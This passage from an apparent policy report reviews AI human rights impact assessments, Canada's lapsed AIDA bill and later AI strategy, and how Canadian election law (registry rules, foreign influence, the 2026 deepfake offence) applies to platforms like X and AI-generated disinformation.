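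Gaumond and Régis asked the US government to add questions to its form about error rates and about why a project needs an opaque algorithm rather than a simpler one. They proposed that agencies be required to complete the form before developing, buying or using AI, or at least high-risk AI such as software that predicts reoffending. A 2002 law that requires privacy assessments for federal information technology provided a precedent. In March 2024, the White House budget office ordered agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights. The memorandum that replaced this order in April 2025 kept an impact assessment for high-impact uses.

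The authors were worried about the technical standards that would support the EU's AI Act. In December 2022, the European Commission drafted a request for ten standards. None was specifically about human rights, and the bodies that would write them specialised in product safety. The authors wanted the Commission to add a human rights assessment. They also supported a proposal to include human rights in the risk management required of providers of high-risk systems, and welcomed an amendment that would have required every user of such a system to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

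The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires some assessment of human rights risks. Providers' risk management must now cover risks to fundamental rights, and Article 27 requires some users to assess those risks before they first use a high-risk system. These users must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. They must also plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain, and notify a public authority of the results.

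However, Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so a company could screen applicants' social media without making this assessment. Users also do not have to consider whether a solution without an algorithm would work as well. Article 27 is one of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so nobody has to comply with it until December 2027.

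The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA that is closer to what the authors wanted. Its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024. Assessors study an AI system's context, consult the people it may affect, estimate the harm to their rights and plan how to reduce it. They repeat the work as the system changes. HUDERIA supports a treaty on AI and human rights that Canada signed in February 2025, but the method is only guidance, and governments can choose another.

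### What AIDA would have required

In June 2022, Canada's federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a bill that could have made assessments compulsory. Gaumond and Régis published their two articles seven months later. Neither article mentions the bill, and Gaumond does not appear to have commented on it elsewhere.

AIDA would have regulated AI in international and interprovincial trade. It would not have applied to federal institutions, or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the intelligence agencies. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system would have had to assess whether it was "high-impact". If it was, they would have had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm" or "biased output", and monitor whether their measures worked.

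*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) includes an annotated text that gives the bill's definitions of harm and biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant output that, without justification, put someone at a disadvantage on a ground of discrimination listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act. The bill left "high-impact" for the government to define later by regulation, and the law firm Blakes described the term as "yet-to-be-defined" when the bill appeared.

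In November 2023, the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent Parliament a long set of amendments with an explanation from the department, ISED (2023). They defined high-impact systems by seven classes of use:

- employment, including hiring and promotion
- access to services, their price and their order of priority
- biometric identification without consent, and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
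- moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The cabinet could change the list, but had to consider effects on human rights and whether other laws already regulated the use well enough.

The amendments also divided the duties by role. Before supplying a high-impact system for the first time, a company had to assess the adverse impacts of its intended and foreseeable uses, test its safeguards and make human oversight possible. If the system caused serious harm, or nearly did, whoever ran it had to stop it until they had fixed the problem. Separate duties applied to general-purpose systems, including an outside assessment of compliance and "best efforts" to make their output recognisable as AI-generated.

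Under the original bill, the minister would have enforced the law with support from a new AI and Data Commissioner. Some people saw a conflict of interest, because the minister's department also promotes economic development. The amendments would have given the commissioner powers to enter premises, conduct audits and test systems. But the commissioner would still have worked inside the department, and the minister could still have ordered a company to fix a problem.

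### AIDA and the criteria of 2023

Gaumond and Régis never applied their criteria to AIDA, but the bill meets their requirement for legal force. The amended version also covers training data, testing and operation after release, which partly meets their call for technical scrutiny throughout a system's life. But they wanted assessment to begin with the first design, and the bill's duties would have started only when a system reached the market or went into use.

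AIDA does much worse on the range of rights it covers. A student might skip a protest because an employer's software might find a photograph of it. The student has suffered no injury or damage to property and could hardly prove an economic loss, and the software has not discriminated on a prohibited ground. The amendments added hiring and content moderation to the list, and ISED acknowledged that moderation affects Canadians' ability to express themselves, but the definition of harm stayed the same. A company had to assess "adverse impacts", which could include a loss of free speech, but it had to mitigate only risks of harm or biased output. Unless later regulations required more, a company that found its software discouraged people from speaking would not have had to fix the problem.

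AIDA might not have covered other cases from the 2023 articles. Education was not one of the seven classes, and monitoring software for campuses does not clearly fit any of them. The Dutch motion targeted public institutions, whereas AIDA exempted federal ones. ISED replied that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already binds the government, that federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and that AIDA would still cover commercial systems sold to police, courts and hospitals.

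Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group objected that AIDA did not mention human rights, according to The Hill Times (2022). Critics quoted by The Logic wanted the law to address collective harms and workers' rights, and thought its enforcer lacked independence. In a document published by OpenMedia, a digital rights group, a coalition of organisations and academics called AIDA "fundamentally broken". They wanted Parliament to separate it from Bill C-27 and send it back for public consultation and extensive redrafting.

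Ariel Laver, a lawyer who advises technology companies, said that some had the opposite complaint, fearing that AIDA would be more restrictive than the EU's AI Act (Mach, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*). Laver doubted that a country with a smaller economy could have the strictest law and still keep its AI companies.

The minister, Champagne, argued mainly that rejecting the bill would leave AI unregulated for many more years, and that rules are harder to introduce once people and companies are used to having none. He also argued that uncertainty would drive away investors. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who heads an AI safety group, took a middle position. The group's brief, *Recommandations quant à la Loi sur l'intelligence artificielle et les données*, asked MPs not to abandon AIDA but to take the time to cover the full range of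 AI's risks.

The bill passed second reading in April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, but had not become law when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, ending the session and every bill still in progress. Brandusescu and Sieber, in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, blame the bill's own shortcomings for the delays that kept it from passing. Champagne was right that delay was harmful, though, since Canada still has no general AI law. A flawed statute would at least have given later governments something to amend and a commissioner with the power to inspect systems.

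### Several laws instead of one

The federal government has not tried again. On 4 June 2026 it published *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a five-year plan that concentrates on getting more people and businesses to use AI. The government aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. To build trust, it promises new privacy and online safety laws, a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and 50 million dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The actions in the strategy's chapter on protecting Canadians do not include human rights impact assessments.

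In *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Fasken sees "no near-term return to AIDA" and expects rules to come from several places, such as privacy law, consumer protection, standards and government purchasing. This has an advantage over AIDA, which would have applied one framework to very different industries. But Max Jarvie, a technology lawyer quoted by Mach, thinks the government has deliberately left a gap. The plan covers harms such as deepfakes and misinformation but has much less on how companies should develop AI, so the law would mostly respond after damage is done, whereas human rights assessments are supposed to happen beforehand.

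Two bills quickly followed the strategy. Bill C-34, on online safety, would require social media and some chatbot services to prepare digital safety plans and deal with harmful content. These plans partly resemble impact assessments, but they concern safety rather than the full range of rights. Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses and recognise privacy as a fundamental right, with fines of up to 10 million dollars or 3% of global revenue. It was still before Parliament in September 2026, according to *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026).

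Bill C-36 has revived the dispute over independence. The bill would transfer enforcement from the independent privacy commissioner to a new commission that reports to the minister for AI, who also has to attract investment. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026) campaigns against this for much the same reason that critics opposed ministerial enforcement of AIDA.

Ontario has come closest to the Canadian method that Régis and Gaumond asked for. The province's law commission (LCO) and human rights commission have developed a human rights impact assessment for AI, working closely with the federal human rights commission. Organisations can use it voluntarily, but as of 2025, Canadian law did not yet specifically require AI impact assessments (LCO, 2025).

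## Elections, online platforms and the Canada Elections Act

Canada has no general AI law, but it has a detailed election statute, the Canada Elections Act. In a National Magazine article in early 2025, Gaumond argued that the government should use the Act against Elon Musk. Musk owned the social network X, led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) for President Donald Trump, and had endorsed Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. More than 370,000 people had signed a petition to revoke Musk's Canadian citizenship. Gaumond shared their concern about his influence but rejected revocation as a remedy.

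Her article and an interview she gave during the April 2025 election campaign deal mainly with money and how platforms amplify posts. She says much less about AI-generated content, which worried Régis and other scholars more.

### Musk's citizenship and foreign influence

Musk became a Canadian citizen in 1988 through his mother, who was born in Regina, Saskatchewan. Canada revokes citizenship only from people who obtained it unlawfully, and Musk obtained his lawfully. Gaumond's larger objection is that once a government can take away citizenship to punish bad behaviour, it can more easily turn that power on opponents and minorities. She compares the idea of revoking Musk's citizenship to Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which she thinks also treats citizenship as a privilege.

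Gaumond proposes using the offence of undue foreign influence instead. Section 282.4 of the *Canada Elections Act* (2000) covers people living abroad who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, as well as some foreign companies and unions. That part doesn't apply to Musk because he is a Canadian citizen. But in 2025 the offence also covered agents of a foreign government, even if they were Canadian, and Gaumond reasoned that Musk's work at DOGE made him one. A prosecutor would have had to prove this. Parliament has since replaced the wording with terms from a statute on foreign interference, so her argument would now depend on how that statute defines a "foreign entity".

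Gaumond's rule of thumb is that influence becomes undue when someone spends money on it. Under the Act, foreigners must not knowingly incur an expense to "directly promote or oppose" a party, its leader or a candidate, or commit another offence to sway a voter. Musk could not run a sweepstake to win votes for Poilievre, pay canvassers or buy advertisements for the Conservatives. Gaumond adds that he could not buy advertisements on issues strongly associated with the party, such as the carbon tax. This is less certain, because an advertisement attacking the tax without naming anyone may not "directly" promote a party, although other rules on foreign advertising might still apply.

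Musk gave a speech at a rally for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, posted that only the AfD could save Germany, and wrote a newspaper article supporting it. Gaumond concludes that Canadian law would have allowed all three because expressing an opinion is lawful, just as it allowed Barack Obama to endorse Justin Trudeau in 2019 and 2021.

The media exception is wider than her rule of thumb suggests. It protects the transmission of a speech, interview, debate or commentary "regardless of the expense incurred in doing so". A foreign billionaire could therefore spend any amount broadcasting an interview, as long as he did nothing else to influence voters and did not break section 330.

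### Livestreams and algorithms

Section 330 forbids anyone, Canadian or foreign, to use a broadcasting station outside Canada to influence how people vote. During the German campaign, Musk hosted a livestream with Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader. Gaumond thinks a prosecutor could make a case against a similar livestream with a Canadian politician. Parliament had recently amended the Broadcasting Act, and it was not yet clear how far the Act applied to digital content.

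The case would be difficult because "broadcasting station" is an odd description of a social network, and courts are reluctant to stretch the wording of an offence. Parliament also kept the phrase, without mentioning online platforms, when it rewrote part of section 330 in the *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026).

Gaumond expected even more trouble with algorithmic amplification. She cites a study by the Atlantic Council and AlgorithmWatch that found Musk's support on X significantly increased engagement with the AfD. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that X's algorithm was boosting conservative content in Canada too. But according to the National Magazine interview, this may have happened because conservative users interact more with Musk, whose posts X promotes automatically.

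Gaumond replied that Musk "clearly has invested money in tweaking his algorithms". That may be true, but a prosecutor would have to prove that he knowingly spent the money to promote a particular party or candidate. The evidence would be in code and company records, and Gaumond expected X to fight to keep them secret.

### X's missing advertising registry

A missing advertising registry would be much easier to prove. The Act's registry rules apply to platforms that sell political advertising and average at least three million visits a month from Canada. The threshold is one million for platforms mainly in French and 100,000 for those in other languages. The registry must include a copy of each advertisement and the name of the person who authorised it, and must stay online for two years after the election.

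Gaumond wrote that X no longer had a registry. Failing to publish one is a strict liability offence, so the prosecutor does not have to prove intent, but a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. She called this "Musk's Achilles heel". She argued that once the election began, Canada could fine X, or Musk himself, $2,000 every time someone paid to share political content on the platform.

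The Act's section on penalties sets a maximum fine of $2,000, and a court must convict the offender first. The court can also impose up to three months in prison. The registry covers only advertisements from parties, their local associations, candidates, people seeking a nomination, and outside groups that have to register. Gaumond mentions sponsored posts by influencers and lobby groups, but the registry covers these only if the sponsor had to register.

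The total also depends on how a court counts offences. Suppose X published 500 paid political posts during a campaign:

| Assumption | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| All 500 belonged in the registry, and each missing entry is an offence | $1,000,000 |
| Only 50 belonged in the registry, and each missing entry is an offence | $100,000 |
| The missing registry is a single offence | $2,000 |

Gaumond's reading has some support in the text, since one subsection requires the platform to publish information "for each" message. But another requires it to publish a registry, and a court could treat failure to publish it as one offence.

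The facts are also in some doubt. *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025), by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, DFRLab, calls X's advertising repository "entirely unreliable" for investigators. X apparently had some kind of database, so a prosecutor might have to show that it was inadequate rather than absent.

Enforcement could also lead a platform to stop selling political advertisements. Google did this in 2019 because it considered the registry incompatible with its advertising system. Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, warned that companies making this choice still had to monitor their platforms and could be prosecuted for displaying such advertisements without a registry, according to Hemmadi (2019).

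Registries are still useful. Journalists at The Logic used Meta's advertising library to find that Canada Proud, a right-wing network, had spent between about $208,000 and $279,000 on more than 1,400 Facebook and Instagram advertisements targeting Mark Carney between January and mid-March 2025. Carney became Liberal leader and prime minister that March. DFRLab reports that Canada Proud stopped paying for advertisements when the election was called, because of Canada's strict rules for outside groups. This fits Gaumond's view that the spending rules work fairly well when someone can enforce them.

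### Blue checkmarks and untraceable money

In the interview, Gaumond recommended "following the money" and suggested another way to apply the law to X. X gives paying subscribers a blue checkmark and makes their posts and replies more visible. She thinks this "fits the definition of political advertising". It would be easier to prove than a secret change to an algorithm, because X openly sells the service. But subscribers pay for wider reach in general, not to promote a particular message. If every subscription counted as advertising, many people who merely discuss politics online might be treated as advertisers during an election.

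She also worried about payments that investigators cannot trace. Crypto websites were selling dormant Facebook groups, and a buyer could promote political content to thousands of existing members. The Media Ecosystem Observatory found a former buy-and-sell group that now advocated racial purity and Canada's annexation as the 51st American state, but the Observatory's director considered the case isolated.

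Bill C-65 would have banned political contributions in cryptocurrency and prepaid payment products and addressed untraceable advertising purchases, but it did not pass before the election. Gaumond said that the bill "would have made a difference" and was sure that some foreign money would reach outside groups through crypto.

The evidence for this prediction is weak. Stéphane Perrault, the Chief Electoral Officer, told the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs (2026) that Elections Canada had seen contributions by prepaid credit card but none in cryptocurrency. But illegal donors have little reason to declare their payments, and the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, relies on complaints to detect such payments.

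Perrault gave better evidence for Gaumond's general concern. Outside groups may report that they paid for their campaigning from their own funds. Such funds were once a small share of the total but became the majority in the 2025 election, and Elections Canada does not know where they came from.

### Proposals for new rules

Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, in *AI in the Ballot Box*, a policy brief from February 2025, argue that many election laws predate generative AI and are too broad to deal with its risks. They propose four actions:

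- Governments should ban misleading AI-generated content meant to influence an election, and require parties and platforms to label other AI-generated political material.
- Parties should adopt a code of conduct that commits them not to mislead voters with AI.
- Electoral authorities should set up independent teams, under judicial oversight, to prevent and respond to AI-driven disruption.
- Governments should create a group of "International AI Electoral Trustkeepers" to help countries under attack, and agree on how to share evidence across borders.

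Their examples come from abroad. In Brazil, researchers counted at least 75 cases of local politicians or their supporters using AI to make campaign material in the six months before the 2024 elections. Five female candidates were victims of deepfake pornography. In Romania, the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a Russian influence campaign. The campaign also involved a network of social media channels and some 85,000 cyberattacks on the electoral authority, so a ban on misleading AI content would have dealt with only part of it.

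On 1 April 2025, during the Canadian election campaign, Régis and Martin-Bariteau repeated the proposals in an open letter in La Presse, according to IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2025). Their approach differs from Gaumond's mainly in emphasis. She wanted to make the most of existing law but also regretted the loss of C-65, and their proposals would not prevent Canada from enforcing the registry rules.

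Errol Mendes, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, preferred a third approach. In the same National Magazine article as Gaumond's interview, he praised the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to report on their algorithms and submit to audits. The EU can fine companies up to 6% of their annual revenue.

Audits could supply the evidence about X's algorithm that Gaumond thought a prosecutor would struggle to obtain. Voluntary disclosure had not worked. Musk did not reply when four MPs asked him about bots that had promoted a Conservative event in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. If an audit found political bias, Parliament would still have to decide which kinds of amplification to make illegal, and a rule on how platforms rank political speech could itself threaten free expression.

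### The election of April 2025

Gaumond predicted that the election would be less dire than people feared. She said that the situation was getting worse, but that the 2019 and 2021 elections had shown how resilient Canada could be.

She was right about the result. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025) concluded that nobody had compromised the election's integrity or outcome. It found no evidence of significant covert foreign interference and judged the immediate impact of generative AI to be low. American politics, however, affected the voting intentions of millions of Canadians. Much of that influence came from Trump's open talk of tariffs and annexation, the kind of speech that section 282.4 does not prohibit.

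AI-generated content was still common. Researchers identified seven deepfakes of Carney that imitated interviews on the TV networks CBC or CTV and sent viewers to scam websites. They were part of a larger campaign of fake news pages promoting cryptocurrency fraud. DFRLab reports that 25% of Canadians surveyed had seen content from these fake news organisations, and that 59% of those people said they immediately recognised it as fake. About 10% of everyone surveyed therefore saw it and did not immediately recognise it as fake, but this figure does not measure how many believed it or changed their vote.

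The advertising registry would have done little about these scams. The advertisers were not parties or registered campaign groups. Meta's systems had also classified nearly all the advertisements as non-political, so investigators often found them by scrolling through their own Facebook feeds.

Other AI-generated falsehoods did not involve deepfakes. A website called Pierre Poilievre News published an AI-written claim that Poilievre was worth more than $20 million. Other AI-generated sites repeated it, and popular chatbots cited the website as a source, according to OBVIA's *Désinformation, microciblage et IA* (2025). A ban limited to fake images and voices could not cover such a story, but the broad ban that Régis and her colleagues want could if someone spread the story to influence an election.

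The 2025 evidence therefore does not show that the lack of AI rules did serious damage. The Observatory still warned that the effect on public trust could be "catastrophic" in future elections. That is a forecast, but there were few convincing fakes in 2025 and the technology has improved since then, so that election is a poor guide to future ones.

X's registry was Gaumond's easiest case, but no prosecution over it appears to have followed the election. An investigation could be under way without the public knowing, since the law generally requires the commissioner to keep investigations confidential. The deadline for prosecuting this offence is six years, so the commissioner could still act on the 2025 campaign until 2031. But the commissioner's office told senators that it does not actively monitor compliance and investigates when it receives a complaint or a referral from Elections Canada.

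### What Bill C-25 changed

The government introduced Bill C-25, the Strong and Free Elections Act, on 26 March 2026. It revived parts of C-65 and received royal assent on 18 June.

The new law makes it an offence to create or distribute an image or imitation of a voice that people are likely to mistake for a candidate, party leader or election official, with intent to mislead. *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* (2026) explains that the older law covered people who falsely claimed to be a candidate, but not those who manipulated a leader's image or voice to invent a statement. The maximum penalty is a fine of $50,000 and five years in prison. Because the offence requires an intent to mislead but not an intent to change votes, it seems to cover the scam videos of Carney. It also applies outside Canada, although Canadian authorities would still have to find and prosecute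 the fraudsters.

People accused of the offence can avoid conviction by establishing that the material was "manifestly" parody or satire. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, Caroline Simard, acknowledged to senators that this is hard to judge. Her deputy said the office can quickly get platforms to remove obviously false information about voting, but possible satire takes longer to investigate. A misleading video released two days before a vote might do harm before the investigation ends.

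The law also bans contributions in crypto, money orders and prepaid payment products to parties, candidates and outside groups. Recipients have 30 days to return a banned contribution. If they cannot, they may destroy it, which Simard opposed because it could destroy evidence. Most outside groups that have to register must now pay for their regulated campaigning with contributions from Canadian citizens or permanent residents. Groups that get no more than 10% of their revenue from contributions may still use their own funds.

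These changes are law, but some may not apply to the next election, depending on when it is called. Amendments to the Canada Elections Act normally do not apply to an election called within six months of their adoption. Section 87 of the new law exempts many of its provisions from this delay, including the deepfake offence, but not the crypto ban or the new limits on outside groups' funding. Unless the delay is lifted, the ban and the limits will apply only to elections called after 18 December 2026.

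C-25 did not change the registry rules, as the advertising industry group DAAC's *Understanding Bill C-25* pointed out, and it kept the $2,000 maximum fine. But it greatly increased another penalty. The commissioner can now impose an administrative penalty of up to $100,000 on a company for each violation of the part of the Act that contains the registry rules, without first obtaining a conviction. If each of the 500 missing entries in the earlier example counted as a violation, the maximum would be $50 million instead of $1 million. Gaumond's strategy therefore threatens a large platform more than it did before, at least on her reading of the law.

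C-25 does only part of what Régis and her colleagues wanted. Its deepfake offence resembles their proposed ban, and the commissioner may now share information with foreign investigators under formal agreements. But it does not require labels on AI-generated political content. Perrault told MPs on 3 November that he had recommended such labels in 2024 and understood them to be within the scope of Bill C-34, the online safety bill (Elections Canada, *Remarks of the Chief Electoral Officer*, 2026). He also wants chatbots to direct people to official sources when they ask how to vote.
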